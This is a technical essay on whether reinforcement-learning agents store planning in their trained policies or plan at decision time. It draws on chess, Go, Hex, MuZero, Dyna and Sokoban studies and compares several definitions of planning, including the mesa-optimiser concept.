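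A network can also get its weights without any training. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote every weight of ten game-playing networks from the rules of the games. Each network scores the available moves in a single forward pass, using conditions such as whether a move wins at once or blocks the opponent from winning. The language model could also solve small games by exhaustive search and store corrections for positions where the conditions gave the wrong move.

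Independently written solvers confirmed that six of the networks played perfectly from every position. On a Connect Four board with four columns and five rows, the conditions needed corrections in only 751 of 104,399 positions. The standard boards for Connect Four and Othello have too many positions for such corrections, so the networks for those boards used the conditions alone. They won more than 99% of their Connect Four games and about 87% of their Othello games against a random player, but lost all 1,600 games against programs that searched three or four moves ahead.

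Garrido Merchán attributes these losses to the missing search. But the searching programs also evaluated positions differently, so the comparison changes two things at once. Networks that another model, Claude Opus 5, wrote for the same games did less badly, winning about a quarter of their Connect Four games and a third of their Othello games against four-move searches.

The clearest failures came in two chess endgames, in which a king and one other piece must checkmate a lone king. Best play takes at most 16 moves with a rook and 10 with a queen. Garrido Merchán checked the networks in every legal position, then had them play 3,000 full games per endgame against an opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network.

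| Result | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Gives mate when one move is enough | 84.9% | 100% |
| Chosen move brings mate closer | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Full games won | 0.57% | 9.13% |

In its 3,000 games, the queen network never lost its queen or stalemated the opponent. Every position it reached was still winning, yet it ran out of moves in about 91% of the games. A value function that recorded only wins, draws and losses would give all these aimless moves the same value. Ties like these can also send an undiscounted greedy agent round in circles. To finish its games, the network needed information about how far away mate was.

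Claude Opus 5 computed the distance to mate for every position by working backwards from checkmate, then built a version of the networks with those distances written into the weights. These networks still chose each move in a single forward pass. They forced mate within 16 moves from all 175,168 rook positions and within 10 moves from all 144,508 queen positions, the most that best play requires in each case.

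The paper's abstract attributes the failure to the architecture, but this result rules that out. In the later discussion, Garrido Merchán instead describes the failure as a limit on the compact rules a language model can work out by hand. The experiment shows that accurate one-step tactics do not produce a plan unless the scores also reflect distant consequences. It does not show that a trained policy would fail in the same way, because training supplies information about distant consequences through rewards and backed-up values. It also leaves open whether training could find a function much smaller than the full table that plays nearly as well.

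### Strategies that training fails to find

Even if a network has room for a multi-step procedure, it may not learn that procedure in training. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this with language models in *The Depth Ceiling*. In each problem, the model reads a list of connections that form several chains of equal length, all starting from the same node. Given a target at the end of one chain, it has to name the first node on the way there. The chains look alike from the start, so the model has to trace a whole chain internally to answer better than chance. The researchers trained each model on a single chain length and scored only the final answer.

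A small transformer trained from scratch learned to solve chains of three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. The March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, which outsiders could not fine-tune, reached seven with worked examples in its prompt and written reasoning switched off. A model only had to beat guessing by a statistically significant margin for at least one number of chains to count as reaching a given depth.

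The models could carry out longer strategies than they could discover. Training directly on six, seven or eight steps never got a model above chance, but models that had learned on five-step problems still did better than chance on eight-step ones. When they failed on longer chains, they often named a later node on the correct chain instead of the first, as if they had traced back from the target and stopped too early. Such answers made up 95% of the errors of one smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B.

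Changing the training signal made the task much easier. Models that learned to write out the steps solved chains of length twenty after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues then gradually removed the written steps until the small transformer could solve six-step problems with two chains in a single pass, twice the depth it had discovered without help. They also cite earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead.

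These limits apply to only one of the ways a policy trained by reinforcement learning might take the future into account. Every graph in the study is new to the model, so it cannot have stored anything about the graph and has to look ahead during the forward pass. An agent in a fixed environment can instead rely on stored values, which can reflect consequences any number of steps away. The endgame networks with stored distances, for example, carry out 16-move mates without tracing any line of play.

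Reinforcement learning may also provide an easier route to deep internal lookahead. Backups work outwards from the reward, much like a curriculum that starts with short problems, so an agent that regularly visits states at many distances from the reward might learn deeper strategies than Xu and colleagues' models did. They did not test this, and trained their models only to predict the next token, because reinforcement learning usually lets a language model write out its reasoning, which makes it hard to ensure that the planning happens internally.

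## How much planning has been stored in policies in practice?

Chess is a good test of how much planning a network can store. Search programs can supply good values for almost any position, and there are far too many positions for a network to memorise. A network that plays well in new positions without searching must therefore have stored something more general than a table of positions and their values.

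Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the percentage chance of winning for every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move. This gave 15.3 billion scored moves from about 530 million positions, and would have taken about 24 years without parallel processing.

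The networks were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with up to 270 million weights. They learned to predict Stockfish's score for a given move in a given position. The agent plays the legal move that the network scores highest. This is greedy choice on $Q$ values, but the network learned those values from a planner's solved examples (Amos's amortisation by regression), not from reward.

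The largest network found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Against humans on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games). The rating uses the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 75%.

However, the same network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings earned against humans and against programs may not be comparable, that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Strong players who reviewed the games found that in most of the network's losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game.

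A tournament between programs gives a cleaner comparison with the teacher, Stockfish. The network scored 2299 and Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per move, scored 2711. The 412-point Elo gap gives the network an expected score of about 9% against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation is still out of reach, and they don't know whether larger networks would achieve it. Going from 136 to 270 million weights added 40 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points on each rating. If every further doubling also added 40 points, matching Stockfish would take about ten more doublings, to nearly 300 billion weights.

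The training distribution had a large effect on the results. Ruoss and colleagues had removed duplicate positions from the data. When they trained a small network on positions repeated as often as they occur in real games, its puzzle accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 83.3% without duplicates, probably because the data was less varied. Another small network was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, which has the same pieces and rules of movement but shuffles the starting position. The stored values were less useful in states that training had not covered, as the amortised objective would suggest.

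### Storing values or storing moves

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three networks, each with 9 million weights. One predicted the value of each move, another predicted the value of each position, and the third predicted only Stockfish's best move. These correspond to storing $Q^*$, $V^*$ and a policy, except that Stockfish's values are estimates. The ratings below are relative to the network that predicted only the best move.

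| What the network stores | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Move values and position values did about equally well when trained on equal numbers of examples. Move values seem better without this control because a game provides about thirty times as many scored moves as positions. Because it stores only $V$, the position-value agent also needs the rules of chess to work out where each move leads, as the theory predicts.

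The network that stored only moves was much weaker in both comparisons. It chose Stockfish's top move almost as often as the network that stored position values (56.7% of test positions against 58.5%), so its errors must have been more serious. This makes sense, because its training penalised every departure from the best move regardless of how much worse the alternative was. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

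A stored policy is faster because it needs only one evaluation per decision. The other two agents need one for each legal move, or about thirty in a typical position.

### Two failures of the stored values

The chess agent sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as a 100% chance of winning. Fast and slow mates therefore tied in value, and such ties can make an undiscounted greedy agent go round in circles. In one game, the agent could force mate in three moves or in five, and it chose five. It could then switch to a different winning line on the next move, and keep drifting until it made a mistake or the game was drawn.

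Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to work around the problem. If the network gives each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the agent plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. The agent that played on Lichess therefore used some search, but only to finish games it had already almost won.

The agent also could not detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, allowing a draw. Its input describes the current board but not the earlier positions, so the state lacks the Markov property. The same board can be winning on its first appearance and drawn on its third, but the network has to give both the same value. A separate check lowers a move's winning chance to 50% if it would complete a third repetition. The check only looks one move ahead, so an opponent can still steer the agent into a repetition.

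Ruoss and colleagues say that only giving the agent some access to the game's history can solve both problems. That is right for repetition but doubtful for drifting. Garrido Merchán's endgame networks had no access to the history either, and they won every game once their weights contained the distance to mate. Stockfish had supplied this distance for the chess data too, but Ruoss and colleagues discarded it. A target that fell slightly with each additional move to mate would have ranked mate in three above mate in five, provided the network could learn such small differences.

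### What search adds to the same network

The comparison with Stockfish mixes two effects, because Stockfish both searches and evaluates positions differently. Running the same network with and without search isolates the contribution of search.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. To choose a move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations through many simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into the values of the moves that led there. After all the simulations, the program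 favours the move it tried most often.

Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and its value estimate towards the actual winner. The next games use the improved network inside the search, which makes the search stronger. Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, in which search improves the policy and the network stores the result.

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. When it played the network's most probable move without searching, its rating was 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 rating of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics cards. The network had therefore stored enough planning to play at a professional level without search, but the gap of 2,130 points means that it would almost never beat the same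 network with search.

Ruoss and colleagues ran similar comparisons for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two chess programs that learned by self-play. When searching, each program used 400 simulations per move.

| Program | Most probable move | Best value one move ahead | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Looking one move ahead with the value estimates played better than following the stored policy, and a full search added another 440 to 480 points. The chess and Go ratings are on separate scales, so the gaps cannot be compared directly. Leela's stored policy alone was as strong as the 270-million-weight transformer. However, Leela saw the game history and was trained differently, so this comparison does not show that self-play stores planning better than imitation does.

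Storing more in a network can also make each evaluation slow. In timing tests by Ruoss and colleagues, the large transformer took 57 milliseconds per move on average, and Leela took 116 milliseconds with its full search. Leela, which searches with a faster network, therefore took about twice as long, and its rating was 559 points higher.

### The exchange rate between training and search

A designer can make a game-playing program stronger by training its network for longer or by letting it search more. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one replaces the other in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies throughout training. He then ran some of these copies on the 9×9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

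With ten times more computation in training, the agent needed only about one-fifteenth as much computation during play to reach the same playing strength. This held until the search tree had shrunk to a single position, where the agent plays directly from its network and there is no search left to remove.

At this rate, ten times the training adds nine times the original training computation and removes fourteen fifteenths of the search computation per move. The extra training therefore saves computation overall once the agent's searches would, without it, have used more than about 9.6 times as much as the original training. For an agent that plays only a few games, search takes less computation than the extra training.

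Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that search only has to find a good move for one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. His results come from one simple game, in which his best agents already matched perfect play on the boards he used. The minimum training computation for perfect play also grew sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column, so the computation needed to store good play rises quickly with board size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites a similar relationship between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. This supports Jones's finding about training, but not the rate at which he found search could replace it.

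### Where MuZero benefits from planning

AlphaGo Zero searches both during training and when it plays, so its final strength does not show which use of search matters more. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the effects of the two uses in MuZero, a successor that does not need to be given the rules. MuZero learns a model that predicts only what is relevant to planning, such as future rewards and values, and searches with it (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019).

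Hamrick and colleagues tested versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Go on a small board, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They switched three uses of search on and off: supplying targets for the network to learn from, choosing the actions that generate training data, and choosing actions after training. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and the full system scores 100%.

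| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Going by these medians, about four fifths of the improvement over one-step lookahead remained after the researchers switched off search in the finished agent. The policy had stored most of what search contributed. Part of the benefit came from better data, because an agent that searches during training reaches more useful states and can learn from them.

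The median leaves out large differences between tasks. Search after training made little difference in most of them, but it was crucial in small-board Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Hamrick and colleagues point out that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. Even in Sokoban, which looks like a planning problem, search after training helped little. Their results are therefore good evidence that policies can store planning in tasks like these, but weaker evidence about harder ones.

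Training the policy with a search that looked only two steps ahead also gave reasonable results, even in Go and Sokoban. Each short search builds on values that already include later consequences, as each sweep of value iteration does.

More search did not reliably improve the trained agents. With 625 simulations per move, many times more than in training, the median score across seven tasks was 4.7 percentage points below the baseline. Errors in the learned model, which accumulate over long imagined sequences, are one possible cause.

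The stored values also caused problems. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the usual search with one that tried all actions equally, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. In Sokoban, an agent that compared the values of all its actions did much worse than one that simply followed its stored policy. This was probably because the values were inaccurate for actions the policy rarely takes, which training had seldom covered. In the chess programs, the values outperformed the policy, so neither form of storage is always more reliable.

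Search was also a poor substitute for training on the states where the agents were tested. The researchers trained agents on a few mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Searching with a perfect simulator helped somewhat, but the agents' scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

### Planning in advance or when acting

Hamrick and colleagues asked how much search adds to a system that already trains with it. In *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, Alver and Precup (2022) compared *decision-time planning*, where agents use their model only when acting, with *background planning*, where agents use it only to improve stored values.

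In the simplest case, both agents store their values and models in tables. The decision-time planner simulates what would happen after each action and discards the simulations once it has chosen. The background planner, Dyna-Q, uses simulated moves as additional training examples for its $Q$ values, then acts greedily. Alver and Precup prove that the two reach equally good policies once their models are accurate enough that planning in the model gives an optimal policy for the real environment.

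Alver and Precup expected neural networks to break this symmetry between background and decision-time planning. Early in training, a background planner trains its value function on the model's wrong predictions, which can slow learning or do lasting damage. A decision-time planner with the same model may choose a bad action, but its value function learns only from real experience. It can also improve on its stored values on unfamiliar tasks. In small illustrative experiments, modern decision-time planners performed as well as or better than background planners, both on the training task and on new ones.

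In MuZero, most of the benefit of planning came through training, but MuZero does not train on invented transitions as Dyna-Q does. It searches from states the agent has actually visited and learns from real rewards. The value of stored planning therefore depends on how the computation gets into the network, as well as on when it takes place.

### More recent results

The Go ratings are from 2017 and the chess ratings from 2024, so they are not limits on what a network can store today. Even in 2024, Ruoss and colleagues cited a concurrent report by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, whose transformers outperformed theirs at a similar size with less computation because of adaptations specific to chess.

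*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) compared planners on PushT, a simulated robot-control task in which the agent pushes a block into a target position. All the planners used the same learned model to predict the results of actions. LePlanner, a trained network that proposes a plan and refines it three times, solved all 16 test scenes in 5.7 seconds of total computation. A planner that optimised each plan with Adam solved 7 in 218 seconds. LePlanner's advantage may not come from amortisation alone, because the planners differed in other ways and LePlanner's training data may have included the test scenes.

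Chen also varied the number of updates his own smaller learned planner could make to a particular plan. It succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 updates, 8 with 8 updates and 7 with 12. All the changes came from a single scene, so this is not evidence of a general trend. In that scene, longer optimisation found plans that scored better under the model but failed when the agent carried them out. Amos had warned of the same problem with optimising hard against a learned $Q$ function.

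*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) studies games that continue while the agent is still searching. The agents have a frozen AlphaZero-style network and a small policy that decides how long to search in each state. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the agent keeps moving during the search by following its stored policy, which takes about two milliseconds per move. A longer search gives a better move, but the situation has changed by the time the move arrives.

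The learned policy for search time did better than any fixed amount of search in Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, and in timed versions of Hex and Go. In the first three games, every option used the same average number of simulations per frame, so the improvement came from timing the searches better, not from extra computation. These results show that some decisions justify a longer search than others, and that an agent can learn to tell which. They do not show how well the stored policy would have done without search, because even the shortest option used 32 simulations.

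## Does planning done during training count as planning?

When Hamrick and colleagues switched off search in trained MuZero agents, the agents kept most of the benefit that search had provided. These agents benefit from lookahead done during training but do none when they act, unless their networks have learned to do some internally. Whether that makes them planners depends on the definition, since some definitions cover any use of a model to improve behaviour and others cover only what a system does as it acts.

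### Definitions

Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy for the environment the model describes. The definition doesn't depend on when the computation happens. A chess program's search before a move is planning, and so is value iteration, because every sweep uses the model to predict rewards and next states. Even an agent that has $V^*$ and uses a model to look one step ahead is planning, although they call this case almost degenerate.

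Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define planning more narrowly. They wanted to know whether an agent trained without a model had learned to plan, so they could not make an explicit model part of the definition. In their account, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by these plans when it acts. How it makes the predictions doesn't matter. They acknowledge that planning has many meanings in reinforcement learning and say their account does not aim to capture background planning.

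Bush and colleagues compare their account with definitions from other fields. In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. In neuroscience, Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting an action, or a sequence of actions, by how desirable the outcomes are. Bush and colleagues consider this very similar to their own definition, but Mattar and Lengyel's is more permissive if read literally. In the three-state example, an agent at A that compares the stored values 2 and 8.1 meets it by selecting an action according to the desirability of its outcomes, without forming a sequence.

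A related definition comes from AI safety research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Planning algorithms are optimisers in this sense, and so is the training process, which searches through possible network weights. The trained network may also be an optimiser, in which case it is called a *mesa-optimiser*. Whether it is one depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser because the designer did the searching.

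Greedy choice on a $Q$ function is hard to classify under this definition. Read literally, the definition counts comparing the stored values as a search against a represented objective. But the search covers only the actions available in the current state, and its objective already contains the results of the lookahead. The programmer also wrote the comparison, so training did not produce it. A stored policy avoids the ambiguity because it has no scores to compare. Hubinger and colleagues say that a table that learns the correct output for each input separately will never be a mesa-optimiser.

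### The case for counting it

Planning in advance can use the same calculations as planning on the spot, as the sweeps of value iteration did in the three-state example. Sutton and Barto point out that a program can carry out any search through states as a series of one-step backups. If it stores values in a table and makes the updates in the right order, it gets the same overall result as a depth-first search.

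The remaining differences are which states get backups and how long the program keeps the results. A chess program typically discards its search tree after each move. If it instead saved the result and later reached the same position, it would choose its move based on the same predicted consequences, with almost no further computation. It seems arbitrary to say that it planned only the first time.

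The stored choice also depends on distant consequences. The policy goes right at A because of a reward two moves further on. If that reward had been 1 instead of 10 during training, going right would have been worth 0.81 and the stored entry would be "left". Ordinary usage also supports counting this as planning, since we say that someone who works out a route in the evening and follows it the next morning has planned the trip.

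### The case against

The traveller, however, remembers where the route leads and can work out another if a road is closed. At A, the policy stores only the action "right", without the reasons for it. It selects that action without comparing alternatives, and would still select it if the reward at C disappeared.

Hubinger and colleagues describe most plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected because they work, without trying to achieve anything. On this view, a frozen policy is a product of planning but does not itself plan, just as a printed timetable does not schedule trains.

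I find no contradiction between the two cases, because one is about the computation during training and the other is about the policy it produced. Someone can accept that value iteration is planning and still deny that the finished table plans. Sutton and Barto's definition allows this, since it applies only to the process that produces a policy.

### Treating training and policy as one system

A third position is that the training process and the policy together are the planner. Its best support is the definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is the perfect size for reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

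The main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, against 0.30 if it chooses left. If someone swaps the two probabilities so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that learns of the change goes left and still succeeds 70% of the time. A frozen policy that always chooses right then succeeds only 30% of the time.

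Kenton and colleagues apply this test to a thermostat. If the heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with its design process. Likewise, they conclude that the reinforcement learning training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally is not, because most policies would change only if retrained in the altered environment. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

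This explains why a stored policy can look purposeful, but adaptation is still not the same thing as planning. The mouse could find the cheese's new position by trial and error, without predicting anything. A system can also search and still fail to adapt. MuZero searches with a learned model, and if its actions began to have different effects after training, the frozen model would still predict the old ones and the search would rely on those predictions.

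### When training has no model

Q-learning complicates the claim that a stored policy always contains the results of planning. It learns from real moves and has no model, so even its training is not planning by Sutton and Barto's definition. Yet its updates are almost the same as those of a planning algorithm. Georgiev and colleagues treat each update in their simplified Q-learning as one step of asynchronous value iteration, which updates one entry at a time instead of sweeping through all of them. The difference, as they describe it, is that an algorithm with a model can make a virtual jump to any state and deduce what an action would do there, whereas an agent without one has to go to the state and try the action.

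In the three-state example, both methods end with 2 and 8.1 as the values at A. The same table can therefore be produced with or without planning, and no one could tell which by examining the finished table.

Dyna, which Sutton introduced in 1990, combines the two methods. Its simplest version, Dyna-Q, makes an ordinary Q-learning update after every real move. It also records the reward and next state in a table, which serves as its model. Then, a fixed number of times, it picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, looks up the result in the table, and updates the $Q$ value as if it had just made that move.

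In the three-state example, ordinary Q-learning needed three walks to learn the value of going right from every state. Dyna-Q can learn these values after one walk by replaying its recorded moves before it takes another step. In a larger example from Sutton and Barto, a maze with 47 states, an agent without simulated moves needed about 25 attempts to reach near-optimal performance. With five simulated moves per real move it needed about five attempts, and with fifty, three.

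But Dyna-Q's model only returns what happened the last time the agent took a given action in a given state, and the agent only consults it about actions it has already tried. A list of past moves and their results would do nearly the same job. Many model-free methods, including DQN, keep such a list and train on it repeatedly, which is called *experience replay*.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, develop this comparison. They define planning as the use of additional computation to improve predictions or behaviour without additional data, and reserve the word "learning" for updates that depend on new experience. Replay is planning on this definition. DQN even fits their general template for model-based algorithms, if one stretches the word "model" to include a memory of past moves.

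Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that replay resembles planning with a learned model. If a model perfectly matches every transition the agent has observed, and the agent uses it only to simulate moves it has already made from states it has already visited, the resulting updates are indistinguishable from replay. An imperfect model used in the same way should not be expected to do better. In a small grid world, they found that Q-learning with replay and Dyna-Q with a neural-network model improved similarly as the number of updates per real move increased. On Atari games, a replay-based version of DQN outperformed a published model-based agent while using less experience and less computation.

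Replay stops resembling a learned model when the agent needs to predict the result of something it has not tried. A replay memory holds one outcome for each remembered move, and nothing for untried moves or unfamiliar states. A model can generalise to both, so an agent can use it to search forward from its current situation. In a maze of four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues combined a learned model with stored $Q$ values, let the agent search to various depths before each move, and found that deeper search helped. Whether or not standard replay counts as planning, it could not have supported this search.

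### A table with every answer

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table of sensible conversations. He used it to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. A similar table, listing the best move in every possible chess position, can be used to test definitions of planning. Nobody could build this table, but an agent that used it would play perfectly.

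On Sutton and Barto's definition, whether planning took place depends on where the table's entries came from. If someone computed them by working backwards from checkmate with the rules of chess, planning took place beforehand, but if they were right by coincidence, there was none. The table fails Bush and colleagues' conditions in both cases, because it forms and evaluates nothing as it plays. It is not a mesa-optimiser either. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the table alone is not an agent, although the table together with its maker might be.

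The two tables would play identical games, so a purely behavioural definition would have to count the accidental one as a planner too. That is a good reason to care about how a system reaches its moves, but the argument is weaker for real networks, which cannot store a separate entry for every position. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network solved nearly all of its test puzzles, few of which were in its training data, so it must have learned something more compact than a list.

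A compact program might be a search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a long, complicated maze. Describing every turn on the correct path takes a lot of information, but a general program for finding paths is fairly short. A training process that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a program that can solve any maze, even if it trains on only one. But a compact program doesn't have to search. The hand-written game networks described earlier chose most of their moves using short conditions and never compared lines of play.

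### Imagining a single future

Some systems predict the future when they act but don't compare alternatives. *Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes one for tasks such as pushing a block or moving a robot arm, where the agent sees images of its current situation and its goal. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. One network proposes an action based on the current and goal latent states, and a second predicts the latent state that would follow.

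The system proposes an action, predicts the result, proposes the next action from that predicted state, and continues until it has five actions. It then carries out all five, observes the environment again and repeats the process. It generates only one candidate plan each time, and it doesn't score or reject that plan.

Across four tasks at four levels of difficulty, the system succeeded in 86.8% of episodes, while the best competitor, which also works without search, succeeded in 81.9%. On the block-pushing task, planning took an average of 31 seconds of computing time per batch of test episodes, compared with 476 seconds for a planner that repeatedly generated and evaluated candidate sequences.

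Du and colleagues also tested their trained networks with a search in place of the single imagined future. Average success on three of the tasks fell from 82.5% to 69.3%, although search did better at one difficulty level of one task. Comparing more plans therefore does not guarantee better actions. However, the test favours the search-free procedure, because the networks were trained for it.

The system clearly forms a sequence of future actions and acts on it, which satisfies two of Bush and colleagues' conditions. It may not satisfy the evaluation condition, because it uses the consequences it predicts only to choose the next action. It chooses the first action directly from the current image and the goal, before it has predicted anything, and no later prediction can change that choice. If the system observed the environment after every action, it would never need the predicted states,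 and its behaviour would depend only on the network that proposes actions.

In a search, a bad outcome five moves away can change the first move. A system that acts on an imagined future without searching has such foresight only if training has already built it into the action network. The system uses the imagined future in place of observations it has not made yet. This is still arguably planning on Sutton and Barto's definition, since the system computes its next actions with a model. It is not an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it does not search.

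### Could a frozen network search internally?

Freezing a network fixes its weights, but those weights define a program that could perform a search. The case against counting stored planning may therefore be wrong to assume that a frozen network only retrieves results.

A network for the three-state example could take the rewards at A and C as inputs, use a few layers to carry out the sweeps of value iteration, and output the better move at A. It would go right if the rewards were 2 at A and 10 at C, and left if they were 2 and 1. Its weights would be the same in both cases, and it would compute the values afresh in each forward pass.

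Some people doubt that feed-forward networks do tree search in practice, because tree search normally relies on loops and branching, while these networks have a fixed number of layers. Others reply that nobody knows what architecture direct optimisation requires. A fixed number of layers limits how many steps a network can take in sequence, but a wide network can process many options in parallel. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, whose designers built a tree search into the computation of its $Q$ values, and suggest that a sufficiently flexible DQN network could learn a similar algorithm by itself.

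They also offer a toy model of when training would favour this. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidate policies. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of optimisation when it acts uses up $f(x)$ of them, and the rest is spread over all the situations. Each situation then receives

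$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With one kind of situation, the best choice is $x = 0.5$, so nearly all the work goes into stored responses. With ten kinds, the best choice is $x = 5$, which gives each situation 12.5 bits instead of the 10 from stored responses alone. With twenty, all the work should go into the ability to search. These numbers are only illustrative, and real situations overlap, which makes stored responses more useful than the formula implies. But the model gives a reason to expect more internal search in varied environments than in a single fixed one.

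Hubinger and colleagues expect that penalising running time would favour precomputed heuristics, while penalising program length would favour search. In 2019 they also thought that a plain DQN agent, if it could learn to play chess well, would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Ruoss and colleagues' network now plays strong chess in single forward passes, though it learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than by Q-learning. We can't tell from its strength alone whether it searches.

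### Which parts of the dispute are verbal?

People who agree on every update in value iteration, Dyna and replay, and on how the trained agent picks its actions, can still disagree about which of these to call planning. No experiment would settle that disagreement, but they can avoid it by saying when the computation took place and what information it used.

Whether a particular network computes and compares possible futures as it acts is a factual question. If the effects of its actions change, a policy that only retrieves stored results will keep making the same choices until further training changes those choices, while one that works out consequences from its input can respond at once if the input describes the change. If a network compares plans, its activations should also carry information about them, and changing that information should change what the agent does. Bush and colleagues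 report evidence of this kind for their Sokoban agent.

The table below applies the definitions to five systems after training. The first three act greedily on a table of $Q$ values, and "trivially" means that they search only by comparing those stored values. The columns use the definitions of Sutton and Barto, van Hasselt and colleagues, Bush and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues, in that order. The answers in the last column are for the finished system alone. They would all become "yes" if the training process counted as part of the system, because retraining under the new conditions would produce a different policy.

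| System | Used a model to improve the policy or choose actions | Used extra computation without new data | Forms, evaluates and follows plans as it acts | Searches as it acts | Adapts to new action effects without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-iteration table | Yes | Yes | No | Trivially | No |
| Q-learning | No | Only with replay | No | Trivially | No |
| Dyna | Yes | Yes | No | Trivially | No |
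| AlphaZero's network without search | Yes, in training | Yes, in training | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| MuZero with search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

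## Can behaviour show whether a plan was stored or made on the spot?

On problems covered in training, an agent with perfect stored values and an agent with a perfect planner choose the same actions, so we can't tell them apart by their ordinary performance. Imperfect agents can also perform alike. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks trained on the box-pushing puzzle. One has a memory that lets it continue a computation from one move to the next, and it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels. The other computes every move from scratch and solved 97.9%.

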